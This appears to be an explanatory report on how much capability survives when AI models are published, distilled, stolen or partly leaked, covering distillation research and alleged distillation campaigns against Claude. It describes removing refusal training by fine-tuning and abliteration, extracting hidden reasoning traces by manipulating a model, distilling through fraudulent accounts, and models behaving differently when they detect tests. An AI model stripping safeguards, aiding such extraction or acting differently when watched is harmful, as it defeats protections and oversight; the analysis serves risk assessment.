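# How Much the Remaining Capability of Reused, Distilled or Leaked AI Models Matters for Risk

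## What residual capability is and how a model comes to have it

An AI model's capabilities can spread beyond its developer when the developer publishes the model, a competitor trains a cheaper one to imitate it, a thief copies it, or part of it leaks. The new holder's model is often weaker than the original and usually lacks its protections against misuse. Residual capability is what that model can still do, including what its holder could get it to do with some further work. It matters for risk because it limits how much harm an unprotected model can do, which may range from none to helping somebody break into a hospital's network.

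### Weights, evaluations and safeguards

The models in this report are general-purpose ones, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little until the model turns a question into a useful answer. Everything the model has learned is stored in these numbers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses how many resources it takes to produce them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing by comparison. Anyone who has the file and the hardware can run the model and train it further on examples of their own choosing, which is called fine-tuning.

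A capability is a task that a model can perform, together with how well it performs it and under what conditions. To measure one, evaluators give the model a set of tasks and count its successes. (A benchmark is a standard set that many people use to compare models.) If a model writes a program that breaks into a test server, it has shown that it can, but a failure may be due to a clumsy instruction, a missing tool or a trained reluctance to try. Bengio and colleagues add that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats ordinary test results as a lower bound on what a model might do at its worst. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, wrote the framework jointly. It asks developers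 to attack their own models before release, for instance by fine-tuning them for harmful work, to get closer to the upper limit. Even then, the result is limited to what one team could do with its budget.

Safeguards are measures that limit what users can get from a model. Developers build some into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others are filters, separate programs on the developer's servers that check inputs and outputs and block some of them. The developer may also monitor accounts for patterns of abuse and cut off the customers responsible. Filters and monitoring are not part of the weights, so someone who runs the model on their own machine runs it without them.

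Trained refusals carry over along with a model's capabilities, but they are easier to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to advanced models, reviews a series of experiments and concludes that safety behaviour from fine-tuning is shallow and easy for anyone with the weights to reverse. Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful training examples can be enough, and that an attacker can prompt the model itself to write them. The likely reason refusals are easier to remove is that a model builds up its knowledge of chemistry or programming throughout training and relies on it for many other tasks, while it learns to decline some requests late in training and from far less data. Further training can therefore disrupt the refusals while leaving the knowledge mostly intact.

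People do this routinely, often with a technique called abliteration, which makes a model stop refusing requests, whether harmless or harmful. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that searching for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 models. Many of these listings are presumably variants of the same few models, so the number is better evidence of how easy the technique is than of how many capable models are available.

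Unlike other safeguards, filtering the training data keeps a hazardous capability from forming in the first place. A developer can remove hazardous material before training so that the model never learns it, which leaves a later holder with no suppressed capability to restore. The holder can still give the model the missing documents, though, and Tse and colleagues count this among the method's limits.

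### Four ways out of a developer's hands

When a model stays on its developer's servers and customers can only send it requests, the developer can monitor how they use it, block them, or withdraw the model. The most capable commercial models normally work this way, and each route below breaks this arrangement at a different point.

**Reuse of open weights.** An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The copy is complete, including its refusal training, but the developer cannot see who uses it or stop them. Users then fine-tune the model, store each weight less precisely so that it fits on a smaller machine (quantization), remove weights that seem to do little (pruning), or merge it with another model. Some of these changes reduce capability and others increase it. They can also weaken refusals by accident, as fine-tuning does even on harmless data.

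Nobody can recall the result, because the copies people already have keep working even if hosting sites take down the listing. Bengio and colleagues consider such takedowns a significant barrier for casual misusers. Licences are of limited help. Özcan and colleagues point to Meta's open-weight models, which the Chinese military allegedly used although the licence forbade it. A developer can always release a closed model's weights later but cannot undo a release, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this irreversibility as a reason all countries share an interest in managing the misuse of open weights.

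In **distillation**, someone puts many questions to a strong model (the teacher) and trains another model (the student) on the answers, without copying the teacher's weights. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make small versions that cost less to run or fit on a phone. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, contrasts this with adversarial distillation, which an outsider does covertly and usually against the developer's terms of use. A developer distilling its own model can also train the student on the teacher's internal activations, or on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every word it might have written, whereas an outsider often sees only the finished text.

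Distillation passes on a sample of the teacher's behaviour. How much the student learns from it depends partly on how many answers the outsider could collect, how much computing power they have for training, and how capable the student already was. The teacher's filters and monitoring do not transfer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the student learns little, if any, of the teacher's safety training. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) likewise reports that copiers obtain the capability without building proportionate safeguards. Both sources have a commercial interest in this claim, since the companies concerned lose business to the copies. It is still plausible, because someone collecting answers as training material has every reason to discard the refusals. The developer can ban the accounts, but it cannot recall the answers already collected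 or the student trained on them.

In a full leak, a thief copies the complete weights and gets the same thing as a downloader of open weights, but from a model that its developer never meant to publish. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of reporting by the *Financial Times*, explains that this is attractive because the thief gains much of the capability without paying for its development and can use it without the company's restrictions. The thief probably doesn't gain all of the capability, because a commercial product also relies on software around the model, such as search tools and the code that lets it act on a computer.

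Outsiders cannot easily judge how likely such a theft is. Two unnamed people told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below the third of five levels on a security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level can fend off ordinary attacks but remains exposed to espionage by technically advanced states. Anthropic concedes that it needs to invest more against that threat. A stolen copy, like a published one, cannot be recalled. Fewer people hold it, at least at first, since a thief may prefer to keep it private, and the developer may then not know about the theft.

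Sometimes only part of a model leaks, and the results vary more than with the other routes. A compressed copy still works, though perhaps somewhat less well. A few of a model's layers, the sets of numbers it applies in turn, will not run usefully alone, but they might reduce the work of training another model. Reasoning traces, the intermediate text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, contain no weights, but they are such good training material that companies usually hide them from customers. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* describes a campaign in which the operators got the traces by manipulating the model into reproducing them in visible form, without breaking encryption or entering a database.

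A leak of traces can lead to distillation, in which someone uses the leaked traces to train another model. The safeguards are lost whether or not distillation follows, because a trace contains the working of a problem but none of the filtering that OpenAI applies to what users see. OpenAI has since closed one such pathway, which prevents further losses through it but doesn't affect the traces that others already hold.

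### The definition

The source model is the original, and the derived model is whatever results from copying, altering, distilling or leaking it. Residual capability is what the derived model can do, including what its holder could restore or add at a stated cost.

C(k) is the best score on a given test that the holder could reach by spending at most k on further training and tools. C(0), the score of the model as found, is its retained capability. C(k) never falls as k grows, because the holder can always leave extra money unspent. The difference C(k) − C(0) is the gain from the spending, which is recoverable capability where it restores something the source model could do before compression or careless copying damaged it, and an addition where it gives the model an ability the source never had. Someone who feeds hazardous documents to a model that never saw any in training is adding capability,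 even if it looks like recovery to an outside observer.

The definition needs a stated cost. Given enough money, a holder could retrain almost any model into one of the best in the world, so every derived model would have the same residual capability and we would be measuring the holder's budget. The stated cost must therefore be well below that of building a comparable model from scratch. It must also be above zero, or we would count a model as safe even if a week's fine-tuning would make it dangerous. Tse and colleagues lean towards a generous budget. They would judge open weights by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, not by how the model behaves on the day of release.

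They also give some idea of what the budgets might be. Ordinary users change no weights and rely on tools others have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software around it, and the best-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to those of a model developer. It would be a mistake to assess each group separately, because a professional team can strip the refusals, repair any damage this causes and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Capability that the team had to recover is then retained in the model those users receive. For published weights, the sensible budget to assume is therefore that of the most able person who might do the work and share it.

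### What it is easily mistaken for

Residual capability is most often confused with *willingness to help*. A model that refuses to explain how to attack a power station may still be able to, and removing a model's refusals makes it more willing to answer without making it more capable. If evaluators test a source model with its refusals in place and a derived model without them, the derived model can score higher on tasks at which it is less capable.

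Resemblance between two models is weaker evidence of shared capability than it looks. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes even introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. A model can pick up turns of phrase, or a name, from far fewer examples than it would need to learn to prove theorems. The resemblance may suggest where some of the training text came from, but it doesn't show what the model can do.

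A model's *provenance* also doesn't establish how capable it is, since a descendant of the world's best model can be very weak and a model developed independently can be very capable. Researchers are working on ways to tell whether one model is a fine-tuned or distilled version of another, which Bengio and colleagues discuss as part of tracing a system's uses and impacts. A positive answer is useful for enforcing a licence or finding a culprit.

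*Commercial value* is a poor guide to capability. Companies distil small models because these are cheap and quick, and a small model may sell very well for that reason while doing less than its teacher. Skill at some step in making a pathogen has hardly any market, yet it is among the capabilities that worry people most. The amount a copier saved in development costs is therefore a fair measure of the developer's grievance but a poor measure of the danger to anyone else.

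### How much of the gap has the student closed?

For distillation there is a natural way to express how much came across. Let S be the source model's score on some test, D the derived model's score, and B the score of the model from which the derived one started. The share of the gap closed is

(D − B) / (S − B)

The numerator is what the student gained, and the denominator is how far ahead the source was at the outset.

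In an invented example, the source model scores 80 on a test of finding software flaws. The student scores 40 before distillation and 64 after. A rival model that anyone can download for free scores 60.

The student now has 64/80, or 80%, of the source's score. It has closed (64 − 40)/(80 − 40), or 60%, of the gap, and it beats the free rival by 4 points. All three figures are correct, so someone could choose among them to alarm or reassure an audience.

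The 80% figure suits a customer who cannot get access to the source model and wants to know how good a substitute the student is. It overstates the effect of distillation, because the student already had half of the source's score before it saw any of the source's answers. The 60% figure excludes that starting score, so it suits a developer who wants to know how much its outputs gave away. An attacker could already download the rival, so the student's 4-point lead over it, rather than either percentage, measures what the attacker has gained. Even 4 points might be serious if some dangerous task needs a model that scores 62. If a stronger free rival came out and scored 70, the student would still have 80% of the source's score and would still have closed 60% of the gap, but on this test it would give an attacker nothing new.

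The formula doesn't work when somebody strips or compresses a copy of the source itself, because the starting model is then the source, so S equals B and the denominator is zero. Open weights and leaked copies therefore require the plain ratio D/S instead. When S and B are merely close, the share becomes erratic. With a source at 80 and a starting model at 78, one point of luck in the student's score changes the share by 50 percentage points. The share can also exceed 100% if the student's makers used other good data as well, or if the source refused some of the questions. Finally, the formula treats every point as equal, although the 16 points that the hypothetical student still lacks may well be the hardest on the test and the ones that matter for harm.

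Published figures often leave out one of the three numbers. The Hindustan Times article mentions a small model that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, a gain of 31.2 points. Without the teacher's score, we can't calculate exactly how much of the gap the student closed. The share must be at least 31.2/85.4, or about 37%, because no teacher can score above 100%. If the teacher scored 80%, the share would be 48%.

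### Two hard cases

Suppose a small criminal group steals the complete weights of a leading model but has only a few laptops, which are far too small to run it. Does the copy have any residual capability?

A stolen model retains all of its capability if the file is complete, even if the thieves lack the hardware to run it. Retained capability is a property of the model; if it depended on hardware, the same file's capability would differ between holders and change whenever one of them bought a new computer. But this definition is only acceptable if one reports the cost of running the model alongside the cost of restoring it, because the thieves can't use the model yet. Tse and colleagues similarly account for resources when they say that misuse risk from the very largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, who can afford to run and fine-tune them. The lack of hardware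 may only be a temporary obstacle, since thieves can rent computing power, compress the model to fit a cheaper machine with some loss of capability, or sell the file to a better-equipped group.

The other case is an old model that led every test a few years ago and whose weights are now public. The weights have not changed, so the model can still do everything it could do then. It may even do more. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, and a holder can try at least some of those on old weights. In the notation above, C(0) stays the same, while C(k) rises for a given k as methods improve and computing gets cheaper.

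The old model's lead over everything else has shrunk, and so, very likely, has its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do by other means. Tse and colleagues regard that risk as minimal where a model only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. The model's lag, the time since the best models first performed as well as it does now, gives some indication of how long others have had to catch up. But a long lag does not prove that accessible alternatives exist for dangerous tasks. If all the newer models that can do such a task are closed and well guarded, an old one without safeguards may still be the easiest way to do it.

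## How much capability a distilled model keeps

A distilled model may keep nearly all of its teacher's capability or almost none, depending on which of the teacher's outputs the distiller can see and which model the distiller trains on them.

### Learning from a teacher's outputs

The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), whose models sorted images and speech sounds into categories. Such a model works out a raw score for each category, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit for category i, its probability is

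q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a model looks at a photograph of a BMW and its logits are 8 for "BMW", 3 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.03%, so an observer learns little except that the picture shows a BMW. At a temperature of 4, they are 70%, 20% and 10%. The ranking is the same, but it is much easier to see that the model treats a BMW as more similar to a garbage truck than to a carrot. Such similarities show how the model generalises, and a student model can learn them from the probabilities instead of working them out from labelled pictures.

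During training, the student and the teacher process the same examples at the same raised temperature, and the student's weights shift so as to reduce

L = T² Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

where p_i is the teacher's probability for category i and q_i the student's. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Raising the temperature weakens each correction by roughly T², so the formula multiplies by T² to compensate, which matters if the student is also learning from correct labels. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

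Hinton and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also learned from the large network's probabilities. Distillation therefore closed 72/79, or 91%, of the gap. This is a demanding use of the formula because the starting point B is a small network already trained in the ordinary way on the same digits.

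A language model does something similar with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it might write next, and a student model can learn to match those probabilities. But customers of a closed model generally can't see these probabilities. In the Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, therefore describes most of what people now call distillation as training on synthetic data.

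A customer with ordinary access can still collect finished answers and train a student to predict them token by token. The answers include the tokens the teacher chose but not the probabilities it gave the alternatives, so the student learns less from each one. The customer can make up for some of the lost information by collecting more answers.

Answers are more useful for training a student model if they include the working. For a problem with many steps, the working shows the student what to keep track of between the question and the result. *Position* (2026), a paper on business uses of language models, argues that a student trained on bare answers may match its teacher on typical questions and then fail on longer ones or on new combinations of familiar parts. Outsiders who can't see the teacher's working try to get it indirectly. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation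 attacks* (2026), DeepSeek gave Claude completed responses and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind them. Such a plausible reconstruction may be good training material even if it differs from the reasoning Claude actually used.

The teacher can also score the student's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Software can often check a sum or a program. For an essay or a research plan, the distiller can ask the teacher to mark each attempt against a list of criteria. This too needs only an account, and the marks are short. But the student has to produce all the attempts, which Lambert notes takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning. A company short of chips therefore saves less computing power this way than by collecting finished answers.

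### What limits the student

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights to imitate ChatGPT. They used up to 150 million tokens of training data, mostly conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of them as equal or better. But on standard tests of knowledge and coding, the copies did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse, so they had closed roughly none of the gap with ChatGPT. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters often missed their factual errors.

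A narrower experiment in the same paper worked much better. The team had ChatGPT generate about 6,000 factual questions and answers similar to those in one test, and a student model trained on these quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Starting from a larger model also helped far more than training on more conversations.

The paper is too pessimistic a guide to distillation today because its base models were weak and its training data was casual conversation with little worked reasoning. DeepSeek's small students are a better guide. They learned from about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 reasoning model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists versions from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, all built on existing open models. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company compares the 32-billion-weight student with a model of the same size that it trained by reinforcement learning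 alone. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) gives their average scores as 71.55 for the student and 58.45 for the other model. DeepSeek concluded that small models relying on large-scale reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still do worse than distilled ones.

The advantage can be much smaller. Mistral, a French developer, made a similar comparison with a 24-billion-weight model, and the distilled version scored 60.71 against 58.91 for the other version. The two developers used different teachers, tests and training methods, so neither the 13-point advantage nor this one of about 2 points is a general estimate of how much distillation helps.

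Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the limits more systematically. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens, varied the size of teacher and student, and measured how badly each student predicted ordinary English web text. Their results fit a formula of the form

L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's prediction error, L_T is the teacher's, N is the number of weights in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. g depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could have achieved alone, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data (B here is not the starting score). A bigger student or more training data shrinks the second term and brings the student's error closer to the teacher's. The teacher's size matters only through its effect on the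 teacher's error.

A better teacher makes a better student only up to a point. Beyond it, the teacher's probabilities are so hard for the student to imitate that the student ends up worse, an effect known as the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues gave their students the full probabilities and used much smaller models than today's best, so the effect may differ for someone collecting text from a leading chatbot. Developers have seen a similar effect in practice, though. Lambert writes in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that teams building fully open reasoning models have struggled to make the strongest models work as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising choice.

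Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training catches up with distillation given enough data and computing power. Distillation is more efficient only below a certain budget, which grows with the student's size, and only if the teacher already exists or will also be used for other things. An outside distiller meets the second condition because the developer has already trained the teacher. In the notation of the first section, distillation should therefore raise C(k) most at modest budgets and less as k grows.

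The choice of outputs can matter as much as their number. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) describes a student model with 8 billion weights that learned from only 37 of its teacher's traces. When the traces were limited to 1,500 characters, the student passed 8 of 18 hard tasks (44%). It passed three (17%) with a limit of 3,000 characters and one (6%) with no reasoning. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a small model may have trouble following reasoning that its teacher follows easily. On 44 tasks unlike its training material, the student succeeded about half as often as the teacher. With two tries to the teacher's one, it reached 70% of the teacher's score.

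### What an equal score can hide

A student model that matches its teacher on the main test may still have lost something the teacher had. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls distillation a lossy projection, meaning that it keeps some of the teacher's properties and discards others. Training makes the student match the teacher on whatever the distiller observes, such as final answers to a set of questions, but the student's other behaviour may drift from the teacher's.

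Write m for the main test score, T for the teacher, S for the student and c for some other capability, such as knowing when an answer is likely to be wrong. People who see that

m(S) ≈ m(T)

tend to conclude that c(S) ≈ c(T), which doesn't follow. To check, one has to choose situations in which c matters, observe both models in them, and average the differences. Wang calls the result an off-metric loss, and it can be large even when the two headline scores are identical.

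Distilled models that work with computer code can differ from their teachers in ways that accuracy scores miss. Researchers tested such models with changes that leave a program's behaviour the same, such as renaming a variable. Wang reports that they found behavioural differences between student and teacher in up to 62% of cases. Under deliberate attack, the students' performance fell by up to 285% more than their teachers'. Both figures are maxima, so the typical gap may be much smaller.

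The losses also depend on the teacher. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compares students of under a billion weights that summarise and classify articles. The student of a system built on a 120-billion-weight model was the best of the small models at classification, scoring 66.3 against 55.3 and 57.8 for students of two smaller teachers. But it was the worst at sticking to the facts when summarising short articles. Only 36% of its summaries were accurate, compared with 74% for students of an ordinary 8-billion-weight model. Testing classification alone would have missed this weakness, though the sample included only 22 short articles.

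For misuse, distillation probably matters most where it weakens a model's ability to check its work and judge its own confidence. Someone with little expertise who follows a model through a long technical task depends on it to notice its mistakes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how well models estimate their own reliability, explains why a distilled model may judge its confidence badly. Its small errors accumulate over a long task and lead it into situations that its teacher could handle but it can't, so confidence estimates that suited the teacher become too optimistic. Whether good confidence estimates survive distillation into smaller agents is largely untested.

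A distilled model is also likely to lose rare material. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-weight teacher from the Pythia family on a million passages of web text. They then trained two copies of a 1.4-billion-weight model on the same passages, one in the ordinary way and the other, the student, to match the teacher's probabilities. A passage counted as memorised if a model, given 50 tokens of it, reproduced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages, the ordinary small model 0.17% and the student 0.07%. Of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary small model hadn't, the student had memorised 18.

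They report that students recover 78% of the teacher's advantage in general ability but inherit only about 2% of its memorisation. The 78% figure matches their results for two model families, measured by perplexity (roughly, how surprised a model is by unseen text), but not for Pythia. For Pythia, perplexity was 17.69 for the ordinary small model, 17.31 for the student and 15.66 for the teacher. The Pythia student inherited very little memorised text, but it also closed only about 19% of the gap in general ability.

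Training on the teacher's written text, which is what most outsiders have to do, passed on 2.7 times as many of these teacher-only passages as training on its probabilities. Applying that ratio to the Pythia count would still give only about 49 of the 1,955. The student in these experiments also had the original passages, which an outsider usually wouldn't. This suggests that a fact from one or two obscure documents in the teacher's training data will often not reach the student unless somebody asks the teacher about it. But a student may retain a fact without being able to recite the passage it came from, so these results don't show that a student lacks any particular dangerous fact.

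Wang acknowledges that not every difference between a student and its teacher is harmful. A student may correct its teacher's errors or refuse fewer harmless requests, and a narrow, low-risk product may need no evaluation beyond its main score. He therefore asks developers only to state which losses matter for the intended use and whether they checked for them. This is reasonable for a product, because the developer knows the intended use, but it is harder to apply to misuse, where an evaluator has to guess which losses would stop an attacker.

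Low scores can also understate what a distilled model has kept. In one of their digit experiments, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student then got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test wrong, mostly because one number, its bias for answering "3", was set too low. After the researchers raised it, the student missed only 14. They chose the adjustment using the test itself, which makes the result look better than it should. Even so, the student had learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits, and changing one number recovered most of the skill that had seemed to be missing.

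### The alleged campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later accused Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, of similar activity between 22 April and 5 June. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank that works on technology competition, collects the figures and warns that nobody has verified them independently. The last column compares each count of exchanges with the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train its own small student models. This gives only a sense of scale, because an exchange isn't the same as a training example.

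| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Alleged targets | Multiple of 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, marking answers, rewriting politically sensitive replies | 0.2 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | multi-step tasks, coding, computer use, vision | 4 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, use of software tools | 16 |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | 36 |

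Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and other technical records. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day. If accurate, this is good evidence that MiniMax thought newer outputs were worth having, but it doesn't show how much they improved MiniMax's model.

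In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* adds StepFun and Z.AI to the list and describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But these are weak evidence of how much the campaigns helped when distillation is cheap compared with training a leading model, since a company would run them even for a modest gain.

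The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August of that year. DeepSeek later updated both models, so the agencies may mean later versions, but GPT-5 still falls outside the period they give. This mistake doesn't refute the allegation, but it makes the list a poor basis for deciding which teacher contributed to which model.

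Few responses from the companies are available. Fox News, which first reported Anthropic's February claims, asked DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for comment but had received no reply when it published. SCSP records a denial from Alibaba, but it concerns a separate allegation about chip supply.

### How much the teachers contributed

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the company couldn't precisely quantify the gain from distillation but considered it "meaningful" and "substantial". In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman want sanctions on the companies involved but concede that the amount of capability transferred is "unclear and disputed".

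Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that DeepSeek's models are among China's most powerful even though it had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax. Elon Musk testified in court that AI companies generally distil one another, and Sokhansanj suggests that DeepSeek's use of Claude may have been close to this normal practice. Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next large model.

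DeepSeek's low count shows that a company can build a strong model without millions of exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek may still have depended on American models, because Anthropic can count only the traffic it detected on its own service, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling ChatGPT as well. A small number of exchanges can also matter for a narrow skill, as the 6,000 questions did in the 2023 experiment.

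The larger campaigns involved enough text to make a difference. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, if each exchange was 10,000 to 25,000 tokens long. Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens in the corresponding stage of its training. He adds that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse, so the volume of text alone doesn't show how much a student improved.

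Much of the disagreement is about whether a student can acquire the gains of reinforcement learning by training on the outputs of a model that has been through it. Klein thinks it can, and that these gains are the main thing distillers want. The researcher beren (2026), of the AI company Zyphra, disagrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. He argues that a teacher's text mostly gives the student a start, and that the big improvements come later, when the student learns from its own attempts at problems with checkable answers and the teacher's text is of little use. He cites DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which started as a base model and learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first training on worked examples. Lambert likewise expects the share of performance that comes from distillation to keep falling as companies do more reinforcement learning.

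Both men have experience training models, and both work in organisations that use synthetic data, so they have some interest in seeing it treated as ordinary. Anthropic sells a competing product and has long supported tighter controls on chip exports to China. The experiments partly support each side. DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student gained much more from R1's traces than a model of the same size gained from reinforcement learning, which supports Klein. But R1 was far stronger than the student, and no published comparison shows the same advantage for a student already close to the frontier, which is the case in dispute.

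Chinese companies also have ways to catch up besides distillation. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), who heads a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, said distillation was probably not the sole or even the primary factor in their progress. She described Chinese scientists as "genuinely innovative". Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives a reason not to rely too heavily on innovation as an explanation, because companies with less computing power are unlikely to discover new methods faster than richer rivals. They could still copy methods that others have published or that employees bring with them when they change jobs. Innovation and copying would both narrow the gap in much the same way as distillation, without any exchanges with Claude.

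### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from July 2026, is the most specific test of these claims. The NSA, CISA and FBI say in their advisory that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 appeared too late to have had much influence, because collecting a teacher model's answers is followed by a long process of filtering, further training and reinforcement learning. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude, probably mostly from Fable, clearly contributed but is "nothing close to the whole story".

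The agencies and Lambert could both be right. Moonshot may have collected a lot of data from Fable 5 and gained little from it, or used it for a late round of polishing that didn't need much time. The advisory doesn't give the number of exchanges with Fable 5 or a score for Kimi K3 trained without them.

Mowshowitz's other explanation is size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model, and he doubts that its practical performance is much better than one would expect of a Chinese model that big. He also notes that a preliminary score on a broad index of capabilities puts it exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. Size is a convincing part of the answer, since the 2023 experiments showed how much a distilled model's capability depends on its base model. The trend line is weaker evidence, because if Chinese companies have been distilling American models since late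 2024, as the agencies allege, the trend includes the effects of distillation. A model could then be exactly on the trend line even if much of its capability came from Claude.

### A comparison that would isolate the effect

Measuring what distillation contributed requires knowing how good the same model would have been without it. A developer could estimate this by training three versions of one base model that differ only in their teaching material. One would get none, one would get answers from Claude, and one would get the same number of answers from the best model that anyone can download. All three would then go through the same reinforcement learning.

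Suppose a model scored 50 on a test of some dangerous skill when trained without a teacher, 60 when distilled from an open model and 62 when distilled from Claude. Distillation would have added 12 points, but access to Claude only 2. A company accused of copying Claude might owe most of its progress to distillation and still lose very little if Anthropic blocked all its accounts. If the model distilled from the open teacher scored only 52, access to Claude would add 10 points, and blocking the accounts would matter a great deal.

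The developer would have to repeat this at several training budgets, because the results of Busbridge and colleagues suggest that the advantage of distillation shrinks as training grows. Distillation might let the company reach a given score six months sooner without raising the level it could eventually reach. The developer would also need to run each version several times, since the same outputs can help one student model and harm another. It would need to test the less visible skills that Wang lists as well as measure a headline score.

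Only the companies could run this comparison for a model like Kimi K3, and they have little reason to publish the result. Outsiders could run it with smaller models, and Sokhansanj proposes that the American government's centre for testing AI study whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities and whether open-weight models already offer the same help. The hardest part may be producing the version trained without a teacher. The web is now full of chatbot-written text, including chatbots' reasoning, so a base model trained on recent web pages has already learned from chatbots. When DeepSeek wanted to rule out this influence in one of its experiments, it used a base model from August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Such a model is free of reasoning traces, but it is much weaker than the models in dispute.

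## How much a partial leak gives away

A partial leak gives the holder a piece of the original model or a record of how it works, whereas someone who distils a model has to rebuild its abilities from its answers. How much the holder of a leak still has to rebuild depends far more on which piece leaked than on how big it is.

| What escapes | What the holder can do at once | What the holder still has to supply |
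|---|---|---|
| A compressed copy of all the weights | Run the model and train it further | Hardware, and repairs if compression did noticeable damage |
| Some layers or expert sub-networks | Very little, beyond studying the model's design | The missing parts, and training to make old and new parts work together |
| A base model, without its later training | Draw on its knowledge by giving it text to continue | Training in following instructions, using tools and finishing long tasks |
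| Reasoning traces | Read them and collect them as training material | A model to train on them, and computing power |
| Code, prompts or internal documents | Copy methods and product design | Data, computing power and the whole of training |

A compressed copy keeps the model's trained refusals, but the holder can remove them, as with any open-weight model. The other leaks contain no working refusals.

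### Compressed copies

A model's file size in bytes is its number of weights times the number of bits per weight, divided by eight. At 16 bits per weight, a standard format, a model with 2.8 trillion weights (the size of Kimi K3) needs

2.8 trillion × 16 ÷ 8 = 5.6 trillion bytes

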